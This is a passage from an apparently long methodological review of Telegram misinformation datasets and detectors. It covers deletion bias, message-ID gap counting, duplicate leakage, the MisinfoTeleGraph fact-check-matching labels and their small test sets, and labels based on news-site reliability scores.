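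Buehling gives the survival rates in a summary of the study, *How well can conspiracy theory content be measured on social media*:

| Messages still readable | Channels | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| After five days | 88% | 64% |
| After seven months | 83% | 52% |

The higher figures appear to be for channels, although this isn't explicit in the summary. They cannot be averages for all chats, because groups were about half of the sample and an overall average of 88% would require channels to keep more than 100% of their messages.

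More than two thirds of the seven-month losses had occurred by the fifth day, and most of the deleted messages that Buehling's program had saved disappeared within 24 hours. A crawler that starts a week after an event will therefore miss most of the messages that are eventually deleted. The rates varied widely between groups, and all the chats belonged to a single German movement, so 17% and 48% are only rough guides to losses elsewhere. Comparable losses occur on TikTok, where *PoliTok-DE* (2025) found that 18.7% of the posts it collected about one German election and 39.7% of those about another later disappeared.

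Random deletions would shrink a dataset but introduce little bias. Buehling tested whether deletions were random by comparing the real ones with 10,000 simulations, each of which removed the same number of messages at random. In groups, text-only messages made up about 58% of the surviving messages but 88% of the deleted ones he had saved. In channels, forwards and videos were disproportionately likely to be missing after seven months. These deletions also remove some of the links a snowball crawl follows.

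The deletions also changed word counts. Buehling ranked the most-used words with and without the deleted messages and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of words in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. In both groups and channels, the real deletions changed the order more than random ones did, and the biggest changes were among the most common words.

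Deletion also affected some subjects more than others. In an analysis using a dictionary of German right-wing populist vocabulary, anti-immigration messages made up a larger share of deleted messages than of surviving ones, while attacks on elites made up a smaller share. Toxicity scores did not differ meaningfully between the two groups, so checking only for toxicity would have missed this difference. Buehling thinks deletion is unlikely to overturn the general trends that researchers report. That is reasonable, but deletion could still affect a text-based detector, which depends on the exact words that go with each label.

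### Counting the gaps

Researchers who arrive late can still estimate how much is missing. Telegram numbers the messages in each channel from 1 upwards, so a deleted message leaves a gap. If a download contains *n* messages numbered between *a* and *b*, then

$$\text{share missing} = 1 - \frac{n}{b-a+1}$$

Suppose a download of the channel Northside Alert contains 415 messages, numbered between 1 and 500. The other 85 messages, or 17%, are missing. Buehling used such gaps to count messages posted and deleted between two downloads.

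The method works in channels and large groups, where each chat numbers its own messages, according to *Message identifiers* in the documentation for Pyrogram, a software library for Telegram. It does not work in the older "basic groups" of up to 200 members. Those groups share one sequence of numbers with all of a user's private chats, according to Telegram's *Channels, supergroups, gigagroups and basic groups*, so a gap may just be a message in another conversation.

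Golovin and colleagues, by contrast, write that Telegram renumbers the remaining messages after a deletion to close the gap, so they matched forwards in TeraGram to the original posts by time. They are probably mistaken, at least about channels and large groups. Renumbering would have left Buehling with no gaps to count, and it would break links to individual messages, which rely on the numbers.

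A gap in the message numbers doesn't show what the missing message said, and its date can only be estimated from the messages on either side. Counting gaps overestimates deletions if the crawler skips photos or automatic notices, which are also numbered, and underestimates them if the newest messages were deleted, because no later message remains to reveal the gap.

Researchers can sometimes recover the missing text from forwards. A forwarded copy survives when the original is deleted, and it records the original channel and message number, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues use to trace a post's path. If message 212 is missing from Northside Alert but another channel forwarded it, the copy can fill the gap. Buehling presented this method at a conference in June 2026. In *Methods and Ethics of Reconstructing Deleted Messages on Telegram*, Bruns (2026) reports from the talk that it recovered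 around 1–2% of messages. There seems to be no separate paper on the method yet, but the 2023 study describes how to count the gaps.

Recovering deleted messages works too rarely to correct a dataset, and it favours forwarded messages, which adds to popularity bias. It also raises an ethical problem, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Counting the gaps left by deleted messages avoids this problem because it does not restore any text.

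### What deletion does to a detector

Neither Kireev's team nor Buehling checked whether the deleted messages were true, so their results do not show whether misinformation disappears more or less often than other messages. Either is possible, because a news channel's moderators may remove false claims, while the administrator of a conspiracy channel may remove comments that refute the channel's claims.

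As a hypothetical example, suppose readers leave 1,000 comments under Northside Alert's posts. Of these, 100 falsely say that the water is contaminated and 100 rebut the claim. In one scenario, moderators delete 60% of the misinformation and 10% of everything else. In the other, they delete 80% of the rebuttals and 10% of everything else.

| | Posted | Left if moderators target misinformation | Left if moderators target rebuttals |
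|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Rebuttals | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Other comments | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 830 |
| Base rate | 10% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Misinformation among comments about contamination | 50% | 31% | 82% |

If moderators target misinformation, the measured base rate falls by more than half. The precision of the detector in the earlier worked example would be its usual 0.64 on the comments as they arrived but only 0.44 on those that survived, so the historical test would understate its performance. This assumes that the deleted messages were as easy to recognise as the rest. If moderators removed the most obvious cases, recall on the remaining ones would probably be lower too.

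If moderators target rebuttals, the base rate barely changes, so a researcher who checked only that number would miss how much the training examples have changed. Before the deletions, a comment about contamination was equally likely to be misinformation or a rebuttal. Afterwards, 82% of such comments are misinformation, so a detector trained on them can learn to treat the word "contaminated" as a sign of misinformation. When used on live comments, it might flag people who write that the water is not contaminated.

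What matters for the base rate is how unevenly the two classes disappear. If a share $s_m$ of the misinformation and a share $s_o$ of the other messages survive, a true base rate *b* becomes

$$b' = \frac{s_m b}{s_m b + s_o(1-b)}$$

When $s_m$ and $s_o$ are equal, they cancel and the base rate stays the same, even if half of all messages are gone. Gaps in the numbering show only how many messages are missing in total, so they can't be used to estimate the two shares separately. To do that, a researcher needs a live collection and labels for a sample of both deleted and surviving messages. Kireev's results suggest estimating the shares for each channel, since moderators follow different policies.

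### Images, edits and removal notices

Other content is missing because researchers chose not to keep it. Golovin and colleagues left image and video files out of TeraGram because of storage and copyright. Only 31% of its messages are plain text, while 28% are photos and 8% are videos. Captions count as message text, so a detector can still use the captions from many of these photo and video messages.

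A caption may not be enough to judge a post, though. If someone posts an old photograph of a flood with the words "Our street this morning", an annotator who sees only the caption cannot tell that the post is misleading. Even if the annotator sees the photograph and labels the post as misinformation, the detector has to learn from four harmless words. Scores on text-only data are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles misinformation that depends on pictures. Some smaller datasets recover part of the missing media content. Golovin's team mention the Schwurbelarchiv, a collection from German conspiracy chats, whose creators used AI to transcribe voice messages and videos.

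Even the stored text may not be what the first readers saw. Lviv Center's *Telegram Archive of the War* (2024), a report on an effort to preserve Ukrainian chats, notes that users can edit their comments and that some chats disable the export function. Telegram also replaces some posts with a notice that it has removed them for breaching copyright or its terms of service. The English-language chats in TeraGram contain about 36.6 million copyright notices. If a researcher labels posts by source without filtering out these notices, they become training examples of "misinformation" or "factual" text. A detector could then learn to treat a removal notice as a sign of misinformation because Telegram removes more posts from some channels than from others.

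### Copies in the training and test data

Only 53.7% of the messages in TeraGram are unique. Many of the others are greetings, bare links or advertisements that channels post repeatedly. Golovin and colleagues kept the duplicates, which are useful for studying how texts spread. But when testing a detector, a random split of the data can put copies of the same message in both the training and test sets.

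If a text appears *k* times and each copy has an 80% chance of going into the training data, the probability that a copy in the test data has at least one twin in the training data is

$$1 - 0.2^{\,k-1}$$

That is 80% for a text with two copies and over 99% for one with four. Researchers call this overlap leakage, and it raises the score of any detector that has memorised the text.

Leakage could be serious in Kireev's dataset, where about 239,000 propaganda messages contain only some 60,000 different texts. The team also used copies to label messages outside the Rudoi channel, which annotators had labelled by hand. They searched the other channels for exact copies of Rudoi's longer propaganda messages, checked everything else posted by the accounts they found, and repeated the search with the new texts. This search would have missed any account that never reused a known text, and that account's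 messages would count as ordinary comments. A detector that mainly recognises repeated texts could therefore score very well on this dataset and still miss propagandists who write something new each time.

Deleting the duplicates would stop exact copies from leaking between the training and test sets, but it would also distort the base rate. The propaganda would shrink to a quarter of its size, while longer comments by ordinary users would hardly shrink because people rarely repeat them. It is better to keep every copy and put all copies of a text in the same set. The base rate then still reflects what a moderator would see, and the test measures performance on unfamiliar texts.

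Exact matching does not catch text repeated across otherwise different posts. Golovin's team found that some channels add the same block of text to every post, such as a list of links to their other accounts. If each post is given its channel's source-level label, a model can predict the label from this footer alone. To prevent this, researchers can put all of a channel's posts on the same side of the split, and also keep together any texts that several channels have copied.

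## German Telegram messages labelled by matching them to fact-checks

None of the large Telegram crawls labels individual messages as true or false. Kalkbrenner and colleagues built MisinfoTeleGraph to provide such labels for German, using articles that fact-checkers and newspapers had published. The dataset has 5,727,631 messages from 13,845 public channels, posted between October 2022 and May 2024. Matching messages to the articles produced labels for 742 of them, about one in 7,700. A detector trained on the labelled messages scored almost perfectly, but its test set seems to have held only about 59 messages, 13 of them factual.

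### How a message gets its label

The labels come from a store of 10,916 articles. More than half are fact-checks by the non-profit newsroom Correctiv, the news agencies dpa and AFP, and the Bavarian public broadcaster BR. Most of the others are from the newspapers *Die Zeit*, *taz* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model called M3 computes an embedding of each message and of each claim or article. M3 handles many languages, so a Russian message can match a German claim.
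2. A program computes a similarity score for a message and a claim.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the program links the two as a pair.
4. The message inherits the label of the text it matched. In the published examples, that is "misinformation" for a claim that fact-checkers had debunked and "factual" for a newspaper article.

The usual similarity score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

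$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and falls as the angle between them grows. Two texts about the same subject can therefore match even if they disagree, like the Northside Alert post and the water board's denial.

Kalkbrenner's team checked the pairs of messages and fact-checks by hand and found that the method confused deaths from vaccination with deaths from COVID-19. It also did not reliably separate side effects from deaths. In messages about Gaza, it could not distinguish claims that Israel started the violence from claims that Hamas did. An accurate report of COVID-19 deaths could therefore receive the label of a false claim about vaccine deaths.

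Even some of the matches that the team counts as successes are doubtful. One English message said that the United States was sending 2,000 marines to the shores of Israel. The program paired it with a debunked German claim that thousands of US soldiers had just landed in Israel. The message could be true even though the claim is false. The program also matched a Russian message about Putin driving his country into the abyss with a *taz* headline about Putin ruining it. That match would make the message "factual", although it is largely an opinion.

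The team chose the 0.7 threshold by comparing the precision of several candidates. A lower threshold yields more pairs but also more incorrect ones. At 0.7 they had 868 pairs and confirmed 589 of them by hand, a precision of 67.86%.

That figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because the paper's counts differ from place to place:

| Part of the paper | Pairs matched automatically | Pairs after the check by hand |
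|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 742 | not given |
| Summary of the dataset | 742 | 651 |
| Description of the method | 868 | 589 |
| Limitations | 873 | 651 |

The counts in the limitations would give a precision of 75%, and those in the summary 88%. The two sets of counts may come from different versions of the dataset, but the paper does not explain the difference. The summary also lists 542 pairs in an "other" class, which are not among the 742. Because the counts are of message-claim pairs, the number of distinct messages could be lower if some messages matched several claims.

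These numbers don't measure how many messages repeat a debunked claim. Comparing every message with every article would require computing about 63 billion similarity scores. Kalkbrenner and colleagues describe the method as slow and suggest computing more scores per claim in future, which implies they did not make every comparison. They also measured only the precision of the matching, so its recall is unknown.

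### What four steps through the network add

In the network of channels and messages, each forward of a post is a separate copy, linked to the original and to the channel that forwarded it. Each message's initial features are its M3 embedding and view count, and each channel's are its subscriber count and an embedding of its name.

The model, called GraphSAGE, then updates all these descriptions in rounds. If $h_v^{(k)}$ is the description of point *v* after round *k*, and *N(v)* is the set of points directly linked to it, one round computes

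$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)}\left[\,h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Vert\, \text{AGG}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\,\right]\right)$$

AGG boils the neighbours' descriptions down to a single list of numbers, and the bars mean that the model places this list next to the point's own. Training sets the weights *W*, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each round brings in information from one step further away. For a post in the channel Northside Alert, the new information would be:

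| Round | What can newly affect the post's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | Northside Alert's name and subscriber count, and any forwarded copies of the post |
| 2 | Northside Alert's other posts, and the channels that forwarded this one |
| 3 | Copies of those other posts, and everything else in the forwarding channels |
| 4 | The channels that forwarded Northside Alert's other posts |

After the last round, two ordinary layers turn the post's description into a probability. The team got the best results with four rounds, the most its hardware could run.

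The forwards contain information that a single post lacks. Other channels forwarded posts from AUF1, an alternative broadcaster, 12,966 times, while AUF1 forwarded three. By contrast, Tagesereignisse der Offenbarung ("Daily Events of Revelation") forwarded 12,533 posts from other channels and had 1,084 of its own forwarded. A text-only model cannot distinguish an original producer from a channel that mainly amplifies others.

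### Scores that depend on one or two messages

The detector reached an MCC of 0.950 with the network, against 0.691 for a model that used only the text. Training on the hand-checked labels gave 0.923. Kalkbrenner and colleagues conclude that the network improves detection and that weak labels do not seriously harm it. The design follows a model for MuMiN, a multilingual Twitter dataset, where adding the network raised F1 only from 57.9% to 61.5%.

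The paper does not give the size of the test sets, but the published fractions allow a reconstruction. The graph model recognised 0.923 of the factual messages, which fits 12 out of 13. Its precision for misinformation was 0.979, which fits 46 out of 47, and its recall was 1. The smallest test set consistent with all this has 13 factual messages and 46 of misinformation, with one factual message wrongly flagged. These counts also reproduce the published MCC:

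$$\frac{46 \cdot 12 - 1 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{47 \cdot 46 \cdot 13 \cdot 12}} \approx 0.950$$

The same method works for the other results. In this table, the MCC values are published and the counts are inferred:

| Model | MCC | Factual messages | Misinformation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.691 | 18 | 56 | 9 |
| Graph, weak labels | 0.950 | 13 | 46 | 1 |
| Graph, weak labels, no view or subscriber counts | 0.901 | 13 | 46 | 2 |
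| Graph, hand-checked labels | 0.923 | 8 | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Graph, weak labels, in an earlier comparison | 0.828 | 12 | 47 | 4 |
| Graph, weak labels, neighbours averaged | 0.363 | 12 | 47 | 20 |

Test sets twice as large would also fit, but only if every count in every row were even, which is unlikely.

If the reconstruction is right, several of the paper's conclusions depend on a single message. The paper reports that view and subscriber counts help because MCC drops from 0.950 to 0.901 without them, but that drop comes from one extra error. The models trained on weak and hand-checked labels made one error each, and the hand-checked one scored lower only because its test set had fewer factual messages. This is too little evidence to tell whether weak labels are worse or just as good.

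The graph model's advantage over the text-only model is larger, with one error in 59 messages against nine in 74. If the messages were independent and equally difficult, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. However, the two models seem to have been tested on different messages. The text model's test set is about a tenth the size of the 742 weak pairs, and the graph model's is about a tenth the size of the 589 hand-checked ones. If the test sets came from those groups, some of the text model's errors could be due to wrong labels. This is a guess, since the paper does not describe how the data were split.

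The test set also seems to have influenced the design of the graph model. Kalkbrenner and colleagues compared versions of the model by their scores on test data and used the best one for the main result, which tends to inflate its score. They describe no similar search for the text model, which is also much simpler, with a single layer on top of the embedding.

Two rows of the table suggest that the scores are unstable. The paper describes both models identically, with four rounds, the same aggregator and ten passes through the training data, but their MCCs are 0.828 and 0.950. This difference is nearly half the advantage over the text-only model.

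The choice of aggregator mattered even more. Averaging the neighbours gave an MCC of 0.363, well below the text-only score, so access to the network is not enough to improve a detector. An LSTM, a model that processes the neighbours one after another, worked better. Kalkbrenner and colleagues think it helps because an LSTM can retain information across several steps through the network. That explanation is doubtful, because in GraphSAGE the LSTM processes the neighbours within a single round, and it is the succession of rounds that carries information through the network.

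### Learning the channel instead of the claim

While checking the pairs, the team noticed that many messages were forwards or slightly edited versions of others. They warn that near-identical messages could leak between the training and test sets, and suggest grouping similar messages before splitting the data.

Grouping similar messages would still leave the same channels on both sides of the split. The model receives an embedding of the channel's name after one round, and some names indicate what the channel is likely to post. One of the most connected channels in the dataset is called impfen-nein-danke.de ("vaccination, no thanks"). The channel with the most connections is called WELT, and another near the top is called BILD, both after national newspapers. They have only 547 and 492 subscribers, so they may be unofficial copies. Posts that repeat press reports are likely to match newspaper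 articles and be labelled "factual". The model could then learn that posts from WELT are factual and posts from impfen-nein-danke.de are misinformation, without learning anything about vaccines.

It is unclear whether the model did so, because the paper does not break down the labelled messages by channel. Splitting the data by channel would show how much the model relies on this. A second useful test would give a simpler model the same inputs except the forwards, keeping the channel's name and subscriber count. If the simpler model also scored around 0.95, the forwards would be contributing little.

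*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) compared graph networks with a simpler model on two widely used Twitter benchmarks, GossipCop and PolitiFact. The simpler model averaged the features of all the points in an article's network and ignored the links between them. On GossipCop it was right 90.8% of the time. Four of the five graph networks did barely better, at 91.2% to 91.7%, but the fifth reached 96.1%. When Karn and Jensen rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90%, so most of the useful information was in the features of the points.

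Forwards might matter more on Telegram than links do in those Twitter networks, where over 75% of the nodes are only one step from the article. MisinfoTeleGraph connects channels through long chains of forwards, but no one will know whether these matter more until someone shuffles them and retests the model.

A detector that has learned which users post misinformation will have trouble with new users. In *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on older Reddit and Twitter posts and tested them on newer ones. Adding information about users' past interactions improved accuracy by 6 to 8%. But 27% of the users in the Reddit data did not appear in the training data and so had no history. For users with no history, Karnam and colleagues filled in the missing information using similar known users, which raised macro F1 by 9 to 10%.

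Northside Alert would be a cold channel. Just after it publishes a post, the post has no forwards and almost no views, so the model has only the text, the channel's name and its earlier posts. The network becomes informative once the post has spread, when a warning is less useful. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) proposes another approach, which gives biased examples less weight in training so that the model copes better with unfamiliar subjects.

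### From 59 messages to 5.7 million

A precision of 0.979 sounds good enough for automatic warnings, but about 78% of the messages in the reconstructed test set were misinformation. Suppose that the share in the full collection is 1%, which is an assumption and not a measurement. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 13 harmless messages, precision would be

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + \tfrac{1}{13} \times 0.99} \approx 0.12$$

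The model would find all 57,000 or so pieces of misinformation, but it would also flag about 436,000 harmless messages.

Even this result is very uncertain, because it depends on one error among 13 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 36%:

| False alarm rate | Misinformation flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 57,000 | 11,000 | 84% |
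| 7.7% (1 in 13) | 57,000 | 436,000 | 12% |
| 36% | 57,000 | 2.0 million | 3% |

At one end of the interval, the detector would be useful to fact-checkers, but at the other it would flag more than a third of all German messages in the dataset. The published results are not precise enough to tell which is the case. A higher base rate would improve precision, and the rate may well be higher in channels that mostly spread conspiracy theories. At a base rate of 10%, precision in the middle row would rise to 59%.

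The interval accounts only for sampling error. It is valid only if the 13 factual messages are a random sample of harmless messages, but they resemble newspaper articles, and most Telegram posts do not. A greeting, an advertisement or a prayer is neither factual nor misinformation, but the model must classify it as one or the other. Its false alarm rate on such messages is unknown and could lie outside the interval.

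The model's probabilities have the same problem. Kalkbrenner and colleagues report that these probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. But a model calibrated on data that is mostly misinformation will usually be far too confident on a stream where misinformation is rare.

Someone could estimate the detector's precision with fairly little work by running it on all 5.7 million messages, drawing 200 of the flagged ones at random and checking them by hand. The estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points and wouldn't require any assumption about the base rate.

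### What fact-checkers choose to check

The labels also depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to check. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users publish. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, note that fact-checkers often don't publish an investigation if it is inconclusive or finds nothing false. Published fact-checks therefore lean towards clearly false claims. In one project described in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022), about 95% of the claims were misinformation.

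The German sources follow this pattern. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) analysed 860 articles that news agencies' fact-checking teams published in 2022. The teams looked for checkable claims that had gone viral, especially on platforms owned by Meta, which pays many fact-checkers for their work. The paper's supplementary tables include 183 articles from dpa, one of the main sources of labels for MisinfoTeleGraph. Facebook accounted for 65% of the places where dpa monitored claims, and Telegram for 5%. None of the 183 verdicts was "true".

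*What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) studies the four German-language fact-checking organisations that supplied the fact-checks for MisinfoTeleGraph, using interviews with ten fact-checkers and an analysis of 4,959 articles. A claim's reach had a clear effect on whether they checked it, partly because likes and shares are easy to count. The fact-checkers also worried that checking a claim too early would spread it further. A false rumour in a small Telegram channel will therefore rarely get a fact-check, and so will rarely get a label in MisinfoTeleGraph.

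An invented example shows how fact-checkers' focus on viral claims can inflate a detector's test results. Suppose that 1,000 false claims are circulating and 100 of them are viral. Fact-checkers examine 80 of the viral claims and 18 of the other 900. A detector recognises 95% of viral claims, perhaps because they appear in many versions, but only 50% of the others. Its recall is 87% on the 98 checked claims and 55% on all 1,000. A test set made from fact-checks cannot reveal this difference, however many claims it contains.

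The two labels in MisinfoTeleGraph also come from different kinds of article. Since fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true", the factual examples have to come largely from newspapers. A detector can then do well by learning to distinguish the subjects and phrases typical of newspapers from those typical of debunked rumours. An accurate post about a rare vaccine side effect may resemble the rumours more than the newspaper articles. If no newspaper in the collection covered the story, the post has no factual article to match.

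The hand-checked labels are more accurate than the weak ones, but they have the same bias because the annotators saw only messages that the program had already matched. Researchers also cannot treat the remaining messages as factual. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that many claims worth checking remain unchecked for lack of resources, so the absence of a fact-check is weak evidence that a claim is true.

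### When weak labels are worth having

Still, matching helps find relevant messages in a collection too large to read. At one minute per message, reading the whole collection would take about 95,000 hours. Reading the 868 matched pairs would take less than 15, and two thirds of them were good matches. If messages that match a fact-check are anywhere near as rare as the matches suggest, a random sample of 868 messages would probably have contained none.

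Weak labels are therefore useful for finding messages for people to check, and they may also be good enough to train on when more manual checking isn't feasible. A fact-checking organisation that wants to spot new copies of claims it has already debunked could use the matching program directly, without training a detector. The selection of claims is not a problem for that purpose, because the organisation chose them itself. People would still have to check each match, since about one in three would be wrong.

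Weak labels are much less suitable for testing than for training. If the same matching rule produces both the training and test labels, a detector that has learned to confuse vaccine deaths with COVID-19 deaths is scored as correct when it does so. Kalkbrenner's team avoided part of this problem by annotating the test set by hand. When the budget for annotators is limited, it makes sense to go further and spend most of it on a test set that includes randomly chosen messages, leaving the weak labels for training.

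## Telegram links labelled by the reliability of the news site

Kalkbrenner's team could label only 742 of 5.7 million messages because each label needed a matching article. Rating news sites is much quicker, since one rating covers every link to a site. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, used such ratings with English-language Telegram chats and had 6,106 labelled examples, each a news site. Their detector therefore predicts whether a site is reliable, not whether a particular post is true.

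### How 11,520 news sites got their scores

The ratings come from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which merged six existing sets. The largest, from the ratings company NewsGuard, scores 8,178 sites on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. For the smallest, eight professional fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each of 60 sites. The others are Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, and a compilation of lists of problematic sites.

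Few sites had ratings from all six sources, so a program estimated the missing ratings from the available ones. Lin's team then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between sites. This sum, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the site's score. It accounts for 68% of the variation.

NewsGuard does not let others publish scores that include its ratings, so Lin's team left those ratings out of the sum. The other five sets together cover at most 9,714 sites, so at least 1,806 sites had a rating only from NewsGuard. The published scores for those sites are based almost entirely on estimates of what other raters would have given them.

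Keßler and colleagues divided the scale into three classes:

| Class | Score | Share of the 6,106 sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | below 0.33 | 15% | Natural News (0.00), Breitbart (0.30) |
| Questionable | 0.33 to 0.66 | 44% | Fox News (0.53), MSNBC (0.59) |
| Reliable | above 0.66 | 42% | *The New York Times* (0.86), Reuters (1.00) |

### Which sites appear in the same chats

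The links come from a snowball crawl that at first favoured chats about COVID-19. Keßler's team kept the 24,658 chats in English and built a network that connects two sites if the same chats share both more often than expected by chance.

A simple count of shared chats would connect almost all popular sites to one another. Suppose there are 10,000 equally active chats, and one site appears in 2,000 of them and another in 1,000. They would share about 200 chats by chance, so a count of 210 is unremarkable. Two obscure sites that appear in 50 and 40 chats would share 0.2 chats on average by chance, so five shared chats would be strong evidence of a connection.

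Real chats are not equally active, and a chat that posts links to everything will bring many unrelated sites together. The bipartite configuration model, which Keßler's team used, allows for this by giving each site *i* and chat *c* a probability of being connected:

$$p_{ic} = \frac{x_i\,y_c}{1 + x_i\,y_c}$$

Here $x_i$ is larger for widely shared sites and $y_c$ is larger for chats that share many sites. A program chooses the values so that each site and each chat has, on average, as many connections as in the real data. The expected number of chats in which sites *i* and *j* both appear by chance is the sum of $p_{ic}\,p_{jc}$ over all chats. The team kept a link between two sites only if, under the model, the probability of a count at least as high as the real one was below 1%.

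The training sites form nearly 12 million pairs. If the team applied the 1% threshold to each pair separately, up to about 119,000 pairs could have been linked by chance, which is about a third of the 350,883 links in the finished network. The paper doesn't mention a correction for this. Looser thresholds of 5% and 50% did not improve the detector, and the team doesn't report trying a stricter one.

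Linked sites tend to have similar scores. The correlation is 0.22, higher than in any of 5,000 random reshufflings of the scores. But a single neighbour's score is a weak guide to a site's own score, accounting for only about 5% of the variation. The network is useful mainly because each site has 153 neighbours on average.

### What the network adds to the text

The detector also uses features that describe how each site's links spread, including how many chats shared them and whether they came in bursts. A second set of features describes the site's articles. To compute it, the team downloaded the first 1,000 characters of up to 1,000 articles per site, computed an embedding of each excerpt and averaged the embeddings.

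GraphSAGE, the graph model that Kalkbrenner's team used on single messages, combined these features with those of neighbouring sites. The comparison model was an ordinary neural network with the same features but no links. In this table of results for 1,222 test sites, the published class sizes and accuracies give the last row and the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Accuracy with article text | Accuracy without article text |
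|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.63 (769 sites) | 0.53 (649 sites) |
| Two other graph networks | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Neural network without links | 0.55 (672 sites) | 0.47 (574 sites) |
| Average of the neighbours' scores | not applicable | 0.38 |
| Random guessing | not applicable | 0.36 |
| Always answering "questionable" | not applicable | 0.45 (549 sites) |

Always answering "questionable" would be right 45% of the time, which makes it a stronger baseline than random guessing. Without article text, the neural network got only 25 more sites right than this baseline, and it never classified a site as unreliable. Averaging the neighbours' scores did worse than the baseline.

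GraphSAGE classifies 97 more sites correctly than the neural network with text and 75 more without, differences that are probably too large to be chance in a test of this size. Keßler and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the network of sites and not from a particular model design. The results with text support this only partly, because the other two graph models beat the neural network by just two percentage points, which could be chance. One of these two models, unlike GraphSAGE, blends a site's features with those of its neighbours, so the site's own articles may count for little among those of 153 others.

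The improvement also looks smaller in the probabilities that the models assigned to the correct class. GraphSAGE scored 0.83 and the neural network 0.85 on the penalty the team used to compare them, where lower is better. A model that gave every site the overall class shares as its probabilities would score about 1.00.

GraphSAGE found 101 of the 171 unreliable sites (59%) when it used article text and 42 when it did not. A text-only classifier found 39, but it read just the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each site's combined articles.

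A detector that misses two in five unreliable sites is too weak to label links without human review, but it could help raters decide which sites to examine next. The crawl found links to about 172,000 domains, many of which are probably not news sites, and only 6,106 had a rating and met the team's criteria.

### New sites from the same chats and years

Keßler's team put 80% of the sites in the training data and 20% in the test data, so every test site was new to the detector. This avoids a common flaw in article detectors. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that such models can memorise each site's label, and that accuracy fell by more than 10% for every model tested when no site appeared in both training and test data.

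However, the links to the training and test sites come from the same English-language chats, and about 95% of the activity in those chats was between 2017 and 2023. The result therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work on sites from a later period or in chats in another language. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* recommends separating training and test data by date as well as by site.

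A harder test would also keep related sites on the same side of the train-test split. Local newspapers with the same owner often share articles and standards, and a random split can put one in the training data and another in the test data. Each site's score is also fixed over time, so if a site's standards collapsed in 2020, its links from 2017 have the same label as its later ones.

### When a reliable detector of sites is wrong about articles

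*Yesterday's News* (2024) distinguishes labels for single claims, whole articles, and sources, with source-level labels being the coarsest. *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, a study of Twitter, states that applying source-level labels to articles assumes most articles from low-credibility sites are some type of misinformation.

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a detector recognises unreliable sites perfectly, and 20% of the articles on those sites are false. In a stream of 5,000 articles, 1,000 come from unreliable sites and 4,000 from reliable ones, of which 1% are false:

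| | False | Not false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unreliable sites (flagged) | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| From reliable sites (passed) | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

One in five of the articles the detector flags is misinformation, which gives it a precision of 0.20. Its recall is 0.83 and its F1 is 0.32. If researchers tested it against source-level labels, all 1,000 flagged articles would count as misinformation and its F1 would be 1. More training on source-level labels could not fix the detector's errors, because it already reproduces the labels exactly.

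Few figures exist for the share of articles that are false. In the *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, 22% of article-claim pairs from unreliable sources were labelled "false" and 17% "true", surprisingly close to the 17% and 20% for reliable sources. However, these are predicted labels for medical claims, and political news may be quite different. CSMaP's *A Modest Ox* describes a study of crowdsourced fact-checking in which New York University researchers had professional fact-checkers judge each article from low-quality sites individually, because earlier work had found that not all such articles are false.

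Source-level labels also miss misleading uses of accurate reporting. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues identified articles from reliable outlets that many Twitter users shared alongside fake news. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in misinformation.

One of their examples is a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, largely because most people had been vaccinated by then, but people could use it to suggest that the vaccines did not work. Northside Alert could similarly post its claim about the local water above a link to an accurate newspaper report about another town, and the post would get the newspaper's reliability label.

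### How many Telegram links lead to low-rated sites

Site ratings are better suited to measuring which sites people link to. Golovin and colleagues used Lin's scores to do this for the English chats in TeraGram. *Characterizing the Dynamics of Conspiracy-Related German Telegram Conversations during COVID-19* (Höldrich, Angermaier and colleagues, 2026) applied NewsGuard's ratings to the Schwurbelarchiv. *Misinformation and professional news on largely unmoderated platforms* (Herasimenka, Bright and colleagues, 2022) compared links to sites on two lists, using a year of Pushshift data.

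| Study | Chats | Share rated low | What counts as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovin and colleagues | English chats in TeraGram, up to 2025 | about 60% of rated links | score below 0.6 on Lin's scale |
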